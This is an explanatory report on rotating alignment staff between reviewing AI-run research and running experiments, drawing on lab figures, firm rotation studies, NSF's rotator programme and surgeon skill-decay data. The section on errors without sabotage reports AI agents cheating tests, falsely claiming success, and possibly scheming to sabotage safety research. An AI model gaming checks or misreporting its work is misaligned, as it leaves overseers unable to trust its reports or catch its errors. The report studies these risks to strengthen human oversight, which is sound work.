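# Rotating alignment staff between reviewing AI research and running experiments

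## Why reviewers of AI research may need to return to experiments

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Much of their work is experimental. They build situations in which a language model could deceive its user or cheat at a task, record how often it does so, change the training and measure again. Until recently, the person who thought of such an experiment usually also wrote the code, ran it and interpreted the results.

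AI agents, programs built on language models that can write code, run it and act on the output over many steps, now do a growing share of this work. In AI-run research, agents design, code, run or write up most of the experiments, and people direct and check them. Those people spend more of their time reviewing work they did not do. Without practice, they may lose the skill that good review needs, a problem known as skill decay. One possible remedy is rotation, which moves staff out of review on a schedule and back into running experiments.

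### What the reviewer of an AI-run project does

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model behaves differently when it can tell someone is testing it. She gives the question to an agent and says what would count as an answer. The agent returns a plan for which scenarios to build, how to vary them and how to score the replies. She reads the plan and changes parts of it. The agent then writes the scenarios and the code, runs a few thousand conversations, analyses the scores and drafts a report with charts. The researcher reads some or all of the code, looks through a sample of the conversations and asks for another run where a number seems odd. She then accepts the result, sends it back or rejects it.

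Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, divides AI research and development into six phases: choosing directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. OpenAI sorted its own agents' activity this way and found that their use grew across the stages of research between January and August 2026, though agents still rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The researcher in the example is in much the same position, since she still chooses the question and judges the output of the other phases.

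Those other phases require more judgement than they appear to. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of automated red teaming, a seemingly routine job in which agents search for ways to make a model misbehave. The job involves deciding which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. The paper also includes a hypothetical agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. In the invented experiment above, that file name would invalidate the comparison without making the charts look any worse.

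### How far the shift has gone

The most recent figures are from September 2026, when Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale, also from Epoch AI, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AL4 is the closest level to AI-run research as defined above. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026). More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

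Anthropic produced the 26% figure itself, largely using its own model. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026, had Claude study how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude evaluator assign the levels. Any tendency of Claude to overrate its own part would inflate the result. The figure also covers AI development as a whole, so the share for alignment research could be higher or lower.

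On 6 September, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is also a company's report on its own work. OpenAI says its staff still choose what to work on, pick the ideas and findings worth following up, and have the final word on scaling, pausing or deploying a system.

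A second *Research acceleration* post (2026), published on 18 November, reported success rates. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) gives the main ones: between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks worth two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% for tasks worth four to eight. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers had changed what they delegate, which may account for part of the rise. Success also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of those to write software for serving models, and work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research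 tasks* (2026). These hidden mistakes matter more to a reviewer than the averages, because they mean the need to step in is not always visible.

One outside check exists, but it covers the speed of progress rather than review. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. According to a summary by Globaia, the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

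Researchers therefore remain involved, with much more work to oversee. In October, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reported that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June. None of these figures measures the hours people spend reviewing, and the closest evidence on that is what staff have said about their own jobs.

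### The paradox of supervision

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code (Anthropic, 2025). Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half thought they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, and interviewees said they actively checked what Claude produced. One person estimated that at least 70% of the job had become reviewing and revising code.

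Using Claude well requires supervision, and supervision requires the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may wear away. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision." One respondent worried less about losing the skills themselves than about losing the ability to use AI safely on important work. A security engineer described Claude proposing a solution that was clever in a dangerous way, as a very talented junior engineer might, and said it took experience to see the danger.

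The interviewees attributed the loss of skill to missed incidental learning, which could affect even a reviewer who looks at code all day. Someone who tracks down a hard bug by hand learns how the system works by reading documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant to the bug. When Claude goes straight to the fault, the person doesn't do that reading. One interviewee used to explore every setting of a new tool and could later recall them in conversation, but now has to ask the AI. If incidental learning is what keeps reviewers sharp, a hands-on period in which they again delegate all the debugging would restore little of their skill.

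Some engineers occasionally worked without Claude on problems it could certainly solve, to maintain their own skills. A senior engineer said that he mostly used AI where he already knew what the answer should look like, an ability he had developed by doing software engineering "the hard way", and that earlier in his career he would have needed deliberate effort to keep growing. TechRadar reported that documented contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly through recruitment. Recruits who start out supervising agents may have little hands-on skill to preserve, so a rotation into running experiments would serve as their initial training.

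Other colleagues saw no problem. One agreed that his skills were atrophying but said he no longer needed them and could regain them if he ever did. Another rejected talk of getting rusty because it assumes that coding will someday return to what it was. Several compared the change to the move from assembly language to higher-level languages, though one of them said that most engineers had lost a deep understanding of memory handling as a result.

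These replies mix the question of whether reviewers need their old skills with the question of how quickly they can recover them. If good review does not require the skills, rotation is a waste however well it preserves them. If it does require them but they return quickly, a laboratory could wait until the need arises and retrain people then. Relearning a decayed skill is indeed usually faster than learning it the first time. But someone has to notice the need for retraining. Engineers who can no longer write a program find out when they try, while reviewers who pass a flawed experiment may never learn that they did.

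The survey cannot show how large the problem is. Respondents were not anonymous, and their employer makes the product they were asked about. Of the 132 responses, 68 came from open posts on the company's messaging channels and 64 from direct messages to 207 people. The interviewers then took the first 53 respondents who came forward, so people with strong opinions are probably over-represented. The best models available at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are well behind those of late 2026. Most of the testimony concerns software engineering, which is only part of designing and interpreting an alignment experiment. Above all, Anthropic did not test anyone's skills, so its findings on atrophy are self-reported. Evidence of measured losses has to come from other fields, such as a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance.

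### Errors without sabotage

Much of the worry about AI-run alignment research concerns scheming, in which an AI system pursues a hidden objective and might sabotage the research meant to expose it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even without scheming, AI agents could produce research that looks convincing, passes extensive human checks and is still badly wrong.

The argument starts from the purpose of the research, which is to give a laboratory an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next system is not scheming. Producing that estimate involves what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much a result on an honesty test reveals about behaviour in real use, since nobody can safely release a dangerous system to find out. Another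 is combining evidence. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe make a strong case if they are independent, but if all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work, they can all be wrong at once, and the true risk is much higher than the number of papers suggests.

Human researchers also make mistakes, but agents' errors will probably be harder to catch. The main reason is that training on human approval favours work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would make, and copies of one model share blind spots. Agents produce so much work that reviewers may rush, and their arguments may eventually become too difficult for any human to follow.

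This argument is supported by telling examples, but not by a measurement of how many errors reviewers miss. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. The paper acknowledges that people currently catch many such errors relatively easily.

Errors caught late can do more harm in alignment research than in mathematics or capabilities research. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, The Rundown AI reported. A mistake in a published proof does little harm before somebody finds it, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a laboratory to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the flaw. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith makes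 the same comparison with research on making AI more capable, where a team loses time when a training run fails and then tries again, while a flaw in a safety case may leave no second attempt.

Carlsmith also explains why so much depends on the reviewer. He distinguishes evaluating the output (is this code correct?) from evaluating the process behind it (is the person who wrote it competent, and trying to get it right?). A manager whose checks would catch innocent bugs but not deliberately hidden ones can still rely on an employee she has reason to think is honest. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI, so reviewers have to rely more on inspecting the output. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about evaluating experimental alignment research, because people have a good record of judging work that is repeatedly checked against data. He is less hopeful about conceptual work, where the main test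 is to think about it.

Recent practice at running experiments plausibly helps a reviewer when an agent has made an error in the code, the test environment or the reading of a single result. It helps much less when the problem is an assumption shared by hundreds of papers, and not at all when it is an argument that no human can follow. Rotation also makes the volume of work harder to handle, since each researcher running experiments leaves one fewer to review. Bowkis and colleagues mention selecting and training human judges, but consider such measures likely to be insufficient and turn to better ways of training agents and to protocols that break a hard judgement into easier ones. Their paper supports the need for capable reviewers more strongly than it supports rotation as the way to get them.

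### If judgement is the scarce skill

A more direct challenge comes from *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026), a personal note written in March. Africa argues that running experiments is no longer the bottleneck in alignment research. He expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work, such as running a set of tests on a new model, within six to twelve months. In his view, the bottleneck is now formalization, which means turning a vague concern into a precise question that research can answer, and strategic judgement about which directions matter. One example of formalization is defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough that a test for it measures the right thing. AI can propose twenty definitions, but a person has to judge which one captures the concern, and he did not expect that to change within 18 months. He therefore argues that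 the field should stop funding capacity for implementation and invest in senior researchers with good taste.

On this view, a period of running experiments looks like a mistake because it would take senior people away from work only they can do to practice tasks that machines do cheaply.

The evidence since March supports him in part. OpenAI's researchers complained in November that agents lack "research taste", and those working on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named behind the company's two latest models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). But colleagues in pretraining described working out ideas for the newer model in conversation with an agent, and one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage. Figures that Anthropic published in June, as summarized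 second-hand by gentic.news, also suggest that this advantage is shrinking: when asked to pick the better next step in a research session, the best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Agents still struggle with some parts of execution. OpenAI's managed only 35% of training-run launches unaided, though Africa's forecast has until March 2027 to run. The division between what machines do and what people must judge is therefore not settled enough to be a firm basis for a plan.

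Africa's note also leaves open where good judgement comes from. He treats taste as something to hire for, and does not discuss how researchers would keep it once agents run all the experiments. The senior engineer at Anthropic traced his own sense of the right answer to years of doing the work by hand. If judgement depends on continuing contact with experiments, Africa's argument supports rotation, because rotation would protect judgement as it becomes more valuable. If judgement lasts once formed, or is maintained by reading and argument, reviewers would do better to spend their time away from review formulating questions than running code. Neither Africa nor Anthropic tests which is true, though the whole proposal arguably depends on it.

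### Rotation and occasional practice

In a rotation, a researcher alternates between an oversight period, spent mainly reviewing AI-run research, and a hands-on period, spent mainly running experiments. An oversight period and the hands-on period that follows it make up one cycle. This is task rotation if both kinds of work belong to one job. Job rotation is a planned move between jobs or departments without promotion, as when an alignment researcher spends a year on the team that trains the models. Evidence about job rotation does not automatically apply to task rotation, because a new job teaches new skills and the aim here is to maintain existing ones.

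The Anthropic engineers who sometimes work without Claude choose when to do so and on which problem, and they keep all their other duties. A rotation fixes the dates in advance, frees researchers from most review while they run experiments, and includes people who would never have volunteered. Including them is an advantage, because engineers who think the old skills are unnecessary also review code. But a rotation is more disruptive than an afternoon of practice. Whenever one person takes over a role from another, they inherit half-checked projects, and time or knowledge may be lost. A rotation is therefore worthwhile only if it keeps reviewers more capable than regular practice would, by enough to justify the disruption.

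Neither Anthropic's survey report nor the AI Security Institute paper describes a scheduled rotation between reviewing AI-run research and running experiments. The closest thing is Anthropic's December 2025 statement that it was considering "new pathways for role evolution or reskilling" and expected to share more concrete plans in 2026. Someone designing a rotation for alignment staff has to borrow from employers in other fields, starting with firms that deliberately move people between jobs.

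## Deciding whether to rotate: evidence from firms and research funders

More than half of US organisations reported using job rotation in a 2014–15 survey, according to Mlekus and Maier's *More Hype Than Substance?* (2021). Researchers have studied whether rotation makes people happier, healthier or more productive, but rarely whether it maintains an existing skill. The evidence from firms is still useful to someone planning a rotation because it suggests what else an employer gains by moving people around and what it loses when they stop specialising. For scientists, the nearest case is the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that borrows academics from their universities to run its grant reviews and then sends them back.

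### What firms get from rotation

Mlekus and Maier, psychologists at Bielefeld University, carried out the first meta-analysis of job and task rotation, pooling 56 studies with 284,086 participants. They compared people who rotated more with people who rotated less or not at all, and expressed each result as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These are the averages that bear most on alignment staff:

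| Outcome | Studies | Correlation with rotation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour flexibility | 3 | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.55 |
| Career success | 3 | 0.31 | 0.11 to 0.51 |
| Job satisfaction | 8 | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| Individual performance | 10 | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Productivity | 3 | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| Competence development | 4 | 0.13 | −0.02 to 0.30 |
| Innovativeness | 5 | 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.30 |

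Rotation is associated with about 10% of the variation in labour flexibility (how easily an employer can move people between jobs) and less than 2% of the variation in individual performance. These percentages are the squares of the correlations.

Competence development is the closest of these outcomes to skill, but the evidence on it is weak. The average of 0.13 comes from only four studies and is not statistically significant (p = 0.10), so it is compatible with a modest benefit or none. Across the learning and development outcomes together, studies that measured rotation and outcome at the same time found a much stronger relationship, by 0.43, than studies that measured the outcome later. A laboratory that wants its reviewers to stay capable months after a hands-on period should give more weight to the later measurements.

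Forty-six of the 56 studies were correlational, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. For example, rotation may advance people's careers, but firms may also rotate people they already intend to promote. Eight studies were experiments and two were quasi-experiments, and their results did not differ significantly from those of the correlational studies. This is mildly reassuring, but ten studies spread over several kinds of outcome are too few to support firm conclusions.

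The source of the performance figures matters more. The correlation between rotation and organisational performance (which here includes individual performance and productivity) was 0.18 in studies that relied on subjective ratings, but 0.01 in those that used objective measures such as company data. Staff may sincerely report feeling sharper after a hands-on period, but that is poor evidence that they now review better.

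Moving between reviewing and experimenting within one job is task rotation, and the results for task rotation alone are less encouraging than the overall averages. Mlekus and Maier expected people to learn more from job rotation, since a new department exposes them to different colleagues and methods. The average correlation with learning and development was indeed higher for job rotation (0.21) than for task rotation (0.09), but neither was significant. The correlations with organisational performance were 0.12 for job rotation and 0.03 for task rotation. Task rotation had the better result only for attitudes such as job satisfaction. None of the differences between job and task rotation was significant, so the data do not establish that either works better.

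The larger problem is that none of the 18 outcomes in the meta-analysis measures whether workers keep their old skills. Competence development is about gaining abilities, so a worker who learned three new jobs and forgot how to do their original one could score well on it.

### Why their reasons do not carry over

Firms usually rotate workers for reasons that have little to do with maintaining a skill. Workers who know several jobs can fill in when someone is absent or orders pile up, and changing tasks relieves boredom and repetitive strain. Rotation can also help managers learn what each person does well, because they see her work in different departments.

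A firm can meet all these aims by giving people new work. If it wants cover, it can stop rotating workers once they know the other jobs, and if it wants to relieve boredom, it can choose almost any task that differs enough from the usual one. To maintain a skill, an employer has to keep sending people back to the same kind of work, even if they are never bored and nobody needs them as cover. A high correlation between rotation and job satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that rotation will keep a reviewer able to recognise a badly built test environment.

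Flexibility is a partial exception, because reviewers who could still run experiments would let some of the research continue if a laboratory had to take its agents out of service. Mlekus and Maier also cite Eriksson and Ortega's argument that rotation within a function is efficient only when people already have experience with the tasks and need little initial training. Alignment researchers who ran their own experiments until recently meet that condition, but recruits who have only supervised agents do not.

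### Specialisation against variety

A long-standing objection to rotation is that people get better at work they repeat. Staats and Gino (2012), in *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks*, tested this at Shinsei Bank in Japan, using data on 598,393 tasks that 111 workers completed between June 2007 and December 2009. The workers processed home loan applications in 17 stages, such as tagging scanned documents or typing in a credit report, and a task took 2.74 minutes on average. A computer system assigned the tasks and moved people between stages when a backlog built up, so managers were not reserving the varied work for their best staff.

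Staats and Gino estimated that a clerk who stayed on one stage all day would complete the hundredth task 3.7% faster than average, compared with 2.3% for a clerk who had divided the day among four stages. But they projected that after 10,000 tasks, or about 100 working days, a clerk with varied experience would work 23% faster than a specialist. This projection came from their statistical model, not from comparing two actual groups of clerks. Each switch between stages slowed clerks down, although they got better at switching with practice, up to a point. Staats and Gino suggested that managers keep workers on one task during the day and vary the task from day to day.

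Part of this result is encouraging for rotation, because experience at one stage of the loan process seems to have made clerks faster at others, much as running experiments is supposed to make someone a better reviewer. But all the stages involved similar data entry for the same product, whereas reviewing an experiment and running one may have less in common. Staats and Gino also say that the kind of task they studied does not include knowledge work, such as that of scientists. They measured speed because quality hardly varied, whereas a fast reviewer of alignment research can still be wrong. Some of the gain may also have come from relieving the boredom of data entry. Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers. Those findings, which she disputes, did not concern the bank study.

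Software maintenance is closer to research. Narayanan, Balasubramanian and Swaminathan (2009), in *A Matter of Balance*, analysed 5,711 maintenance tasks that 88 people carried out at an offshore support operation. Specialisation raised productivity here too. Variety had a more complicated effect, and too much could impede learning. Staats and Gino note that in earlier studies of this kind of work, fixing a bug took two and a half days on average, so each switch meant picking up a substantial problem. The finding about variety is a reason for alignment staff to alternate between reviewing and experimenting on related topics, rather than move to an unfamiliar research area each time.

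Automation may strengthen the case for specialising. *Automation Enables Specialization* describes a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan purchases and then collect payment. Cashiers who scanned faster took longer over the payments, so putting effort into one task seemed to reduce effort on the other. The experiment supported the idea that when a machine takes over one task, workers put more effort into the remaining work and get more done. In AI-run research, this would mean letting agents run the experiments while people put all their effort into review.

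The comparison fails where it matters most for review, because a reviewer has to judge the work she has stopped doing, while a cashier who no longer collects payments does not have to judge whether the machine collected them correctly. Specialisation is an advantage if reviewing is a separate skill that people can maintain by reviewing, and a risk if it draws on a skill that only running experiments keeps fresh. Neither the bank study nor the software study can show which is true, because the workers in both were doing the tasks themselves.

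### Scientists who leave the laboratory to review grants

NSF has borrowed scientists in large numbers since 1970. These rotators, as the agency calls them, mostly serve as program directors, who organise panels of outside experts, assess research proposals and recommend which ones to fund. They typically make up about a quarter of the agency's scientific staff, according to Physics Today. Most remain employees of their universities. They come for up to two years, extendable to four, according to *National Science Foundation* (2018), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). A smaller group become temporary federal employees, usually for one year with the option of another. Permanent program directors do the same job as rotators.

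This resembles a long oversight period between two spells of research, except that rotators can spend part of their working time on research while they review, under a programme called Independent Research/Development. When the office of NSF's inspector general audited the programme in 2012, the limit was 50 of the year's 250 working days, or one day in five, according to her testimony to Congress (Lerner, 2015, *Statement of Allison C. Lerner*). By 2018, NSF would pay for up to 12 trips home during an assignment, according to GAO. NSF still offers the programme to people with an approved research plan, according to its *Rotator Program* page.

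NSF's allowance of one day in five is the best precedent for how much research a full-time reviewer might keep up, but nobody has shown that it is enough. Lerner's auditors found that NSF had not defined the programme's goals or expected results, or fully assessed its effects on staff time and workload. Travel for its 314 participants cost $1.8 million in 2010. NSF later tightened its controls and encouraged fewer, longer trips, mainly to save money. A laboratory could easily copy the allowance, but it would have to find out for itself whether reviewers kept their skills.

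### What the scientists bring back

The most careful study of returning rotators, *Learning by Seconding* by Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein, examines whether academics win more NSF money after someone in their department comes back from the agency. It covers colleagues of rotators who served between 2004 and 2009, limited to those who had received no NSF funding in the five years before the rotator left. It matches them with similar academics in similar departments that had no rotator, and compares how each group's funding changed over the five years after the rotator's return.

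A rotator's colleagues raised about $138,000 more than the comparison group, which averaged about $69,000. Most of the increase came in the second and third years. In interviews, rotators said they had pointed colleagues to areas NSF wanted to fund, helped them frame proposals and explained how the process worked. The effect grew by about $13,000 for each additional year the rotator had been at the university, and it was also larger after longer stays at NSF. A related study, *The value of insiders as mentors* (Hoenen and Kolympiris, 2020), found that new assistant professors in a rotator's department gained research funding within two years of the rotator's return.

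These scientists brought back knowledge of reviewing, which helped the colleagues they rejoined. An alignment team might benefit similarly if a researcher who had spent months finding faults in agents' work then joined people designing experiments. She could tell them which faults recur and what misleading results tend to look like. But a laboratory is most interested in the opposite effect, where running experiments is supposed to improve review. Winning grants also measures success with reviewers rather than the quality of the research.

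Kolympiris and colleagues did not measure whether the rotators themselves were still good scientists after their time at NSF, but their data show why that would be difficult. In the five years before leaving for NSF, rotators published 8.6 articles on average, against 23.2 for their colleagues, although their earlier records were comparable. Some may have gone to NSF because their research had slowed. If they published little after returning, anyone who simply compared them with their colleagues would wrongly blame NSF for a decline that began before they left. A laboratory that let people choose when to rotate would have the same problem judging the results.

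A professor who returns to research may also not return to running experiments herself. The rotators in the study had received their doctorates about 21 years before they joined NSF, and scientists at that stage often direct experiments that students and junior staff carry out. Even a rotator who went back to a thriving laboratory might have regained little hands-on practice.

### What the auditors found

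The auditors were more concerned with what rotation did to NSF. Lerner said short terms give the agency "almost constant turnover", especially among its senior leaders. New arrivals also have much to learn, since most have never worked in government. GAO found that rotators filled 29 of the 88 executive posts in the scientific directorates in November 2017. They still held executive posts in every scientific directorate in October 2024, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025). An alignment laboratory could avoid some of this trouble by rotating the people who review experiments but not those who set the research programme. It would also have staff who already know the organisation, though they would still lose time and knowledge at each changeover.

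NSF also paid an average of more than $36,000 a year extra for each of the 184 rotators in Lerner's sample, mostly to match university salaries and cover living expenses near Washington. A firm that moves its own employees between two kinds of work would avoid nearly all of this extra cost.

Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. Lerner described one rotator who reviewed several proposals with letters of support from her own university, including one letter she had written herself. In a laboratory, a researcher who had just finished a period of running experiments could easily end up reviewing an agent's project that builds on her own experiment or tests her own idea. Someone would have to track what each person had worked on and assign reviews accordingly.

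After nearly fifty years of the scheme, GAO still found that the National Science Foundation (NSF) had no agency-wide strategy for balancing rotators with permanent staff and had not fully evaluated the scheme's results. Officials said rotators were difficult to evaluate separately because they were blended into the permanent workforce. NSF's *IPA Rotator Study* (2022) reported that rotators had contributed to the diversity of the agency's workforce and to its connections with institutions across the country. Those are reasonable goals for a public funder, but they don't show whether a program director fresh from research picks better proposals than one who left it ten years ago.

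### Rotating everyone, keeping separate corps or not rotating

A laboratory can rotate all its reviewers through periods of running experiments, keep separate permanent groups for reviewing and for experiments, or leave everyone in review, perhaps with some protected time for hands-on practice.

The hours available for review depend more on how much time the team spends on experiments than on whether its staff rotate. Suppose each member of a 20-person team spends nine months of the year reviewing and three running experiments, with the experimental periods staggered so that 15 people are always reviewing. The laboratory would get the same amount of review from 15 permanent reviewers and five permanent experimenters, or from 20 people who each spent a quarter of every week on experiments. Apart from the time lost in switching, these plans differ mainly in who gets hands-on practice and whether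 it comes in blocks. All 20 people are available for review only if the team runs no experiments.

Rotating everyone spreads the practice most widely. It also gives the laboratory flexibility, the benefit best supported by the evidence from firms, and carries knowledge in both directions between reviewers and experimenters. The drawbacks also affect everyone. People who are unusually good at review have to stop reviewing for months at a time, and the laboratory has no unrotated group for comparison when judging whether rotation was worthwhile.

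Separate corps make more sense if reviewing is largely a skill of its own. A permanent reviewer who sees hundreds of agents' projects may learn to recognise the agents' peculiar errors better than someone who rotates in and out. Permanent reviewers also have no recent experiments of their own to favour, and they can follow a long project from start to finish. The findings on specialisation in software maintenance also support separate corps. But separate corps do nothing to preserve the reviewers' experimental skill. A laboratory could compensate by recruiting new reviewers from the experimenters every few years, which amounts to a slow rotation in one direction. It would then have to keep paying for a corps that runs experiments by hand even after agents can run most of them more cheaply.

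NSF employs both permanent program directors, for continuity, and rotators, for what it calls fresh perspectives and current knowledge of the field. It apparently expects full-time reviewers to lose touch with research, though it has never measured whether they do. A laboratory that mixes staff in the same way should record from the start which group did each review, because NSF could not tell.

Not rotating is the right choice if good review does not depend on recent practice, or if the skill returns within days when needed. It is also a sensible default for a team so small that losing one reviewer would leave important work unchecked. Protected time, such as NSF's one day in five, offers some protection against losing the skill without anyone having to hand over a role. But review tends to be more urgent than practice, so reviewers are likely to give up the protected day first when agents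 produce more work than people can check.

The evidence from firms and from NSF does not justify rotating a whole team simply to preserve skill. For a laboratory large enough to divide its staff, it is easier to defend a mixed plan that keeps a permanent core of reviewers and rotates those whose decisions depend on the details of code, test environments and individual results, where recent practice is most likely to help. How many reviewers should rotate depends on how fast the skill fades. If it lasts for years, recruiting experienced experimenters as reviewers may be enough, but if it fades within months, anyone who approves an important safety result needs regular practice.

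## How long staff can go without running experiments

A reviewer goes without running experiments for as long as her oversight period lasts. Any limit on that gap has to be based on evidence from other occupations in which people interrupt their practice. The best evidence concerns heart surgeons, because hospitals record the date of every operation and whether the patient survived. Studies of part-time hospital doctors and of doctors who work with AI are also useful, as are the rules for keeping reactor operators' licences active.

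### Heart surgeons after a few days away

*The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation* (Hockenberry and Helmchen, 2014) estimated how a patient's risk of death changed with each extra day since the surgeon had last operated. It covered 56,315 coronary bypass operations that 188 surgeons performed in Pennsylvania between 2006 and 2010. The study compared surgeons with their own results at other times, so that a weak surgeon who also operated rarely would not distort the estimate. It also adjusted for the patient's age, other illnesses and type of admission.

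Of all the patients, 2.72% died in hospital. Each extra day away raised the risk by up to 0.067 percentage points, or about one more death for every 1,500 patients. The effect was larger among emergency patients and among the patients of high-volume surgeons, who performed at least 100 bypasses a year:

| Patients | Rise in hospital deaths per extra day (percentage points) | Rise relative to the group's average | Change in cost per extra day |
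|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.067 | 2.5% | −0.6% |
| Emergency admissions | 0.20 | 5.0% | −0.8% |
| Patients of high-volume surgeons | 0.17 | 6.8% | −1.1% |
| Emergency admissions treated by high-volume surgeons | 0.398 | 11.4% | −1.4% |

Hockenberry and Helmchen put most trust in the last row, which covers 9,853 emergency patients and 93 surgeons. Surgeons have some choice about which scheduled patient to take first after a break. Starting with an easy case would make the break look less harmful than it is, and starting with the sickest patient would make it look more harmful. Emergency patients go to whoever is on call, under a rota the hospital sets in advance. Hockenberry and Helmchen also checked whether patients were sicker after longer gaps, and found no sign of it in the number of other illnesses or the chance of a heart attack on admission. But emergencies also demand more of a surgeon,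 so part of the difference between the first row and the last may come from harder cases rather than less biased measurement.

Costs fell as deaths rose, even after the economists allowed for the fact that some patients died early. A surgeon who has become slow or clumsy should raise costs by taking longer and ordering extra tests, whereas a missed complication lowers them because nobody treats it. The economists concluded that surgeons returning from a break probably miss life-threatening complications they would otherwise have caught. They inferred this from bills and deaths, since the records did not show which complications a surgeon overlooked. If they are right, the ability to see that something is wrong suffers first, and this is also the ability a laboratory most needs from a reviewer. Surgeons would probably not notice the loss themselves, which is another reason not to rely on self-reports.

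Days since a surgeon's last operation of any kind predicted deaths better than days since the last bypass, whose effect was smaller and not statistically significant across all patients. Other operations, such as heart valve replacements, seem to have kept surgeons in practice for bypasses. This is less reassuring for reviewers, because reading an agent's code is less like running an experiment than one heart operation is like another. Supervising a colleague's operation would be a closer comparison, but the records counted only operations in which the surgeon was the operating physician, so Hockenberry and Helmchen could not tell whether supervising also kept surgeons in practice.

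### From days to months

The gaps in Pennsylvania were very short, averaging two days since the surgeon's last operation of any kind, and most patients had a surgeon who had operated within the past week. An experienced surgeon probably doesn't forget how to do a bypass in a few days. Hockenberry and Helmchen could not separate the skills involved, but they mention attention, dexterity and managing the surgical team as possibilities. A temporary loss of rhythm would fit the data about as well as a real loss of skill. They reported the same estimates in the version published in the *Journal of Health Economics*, so peer review did not remove the effect or settle its cause.

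A laboratory also cannot multiply the daily figure to estimate the harm from an absence of several months. At 0.398 percentage points a day, thirty days away would add almost 12 percentage points to a death rate of about 3.5%, and no other evidence supports an increase that large. *The Impacts of Task Repetition and Temporal Breaks in Production* (Hockenberry, Lien and Chou, 2008), an earlier study of bypass surgeons in Taiwan, covered longer breaks and found much smaller increases for their length. Compared with mortality for surgeons who had performed a bypass within the past two days, mortality was 11% to 14% higher for those returning after 3 to 14 days and 22% higher for those returning after more than 15 days. The relative increase therefore did not grow in proportion to the length of the break. The study also found little evidence that surgeons who had operated more before a break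 lost less during it, so a laboratory should not assume that a researcher can take a longer break from experiments after an especially intense hands-on period.

Laboratory and factory experiments on forgetting also suggest that losses begin early. Hockenberry and Helmchen review studies in which researchers randomly assigned people to breaks of a day to a few months from repetitive jobs such as data entry and mechanical assembly. Output fell by a few percentage points after one day and kept falling for months. The rate of loss did not depend on how much people had learned or how quickly, although what they did during the break may have mattered a good deal. It is less clear whether the loss speeds up or slows down over time. Hockenberry and Helmchen cite one account in which each extra day does more damage than the last, and a theory of learning in which most of the loss comes in the first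 few days. If the loss speeds up, shortening the longest gaps would help most, but if most of it comes early, cutting a gap from four months to two would gain little and only very frequent practice would help. These findings also may not carry over to alignment research, because repetitive assembly is very different from judging whether a test environment has revealed its purpose.

Only one study covers breaks about as long as a short oversight period. In *The impact of short breaks from cardiac surgery on mortality*, Huesch (2014) compared all 56,956 patients who had a bypass without other heart surgery in California between 2003 and 2005, according to whether their surgeon had done any such operation in the previous calendar month. Deaths in hospital and within 30 days did not differ significantly between the two groups. Patients whose surgeon was returning from a break stayed in hospital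 half a day longer, but the difference disappeared once Huesch corrected for the skewed data and the grouping of patients by surgeon.

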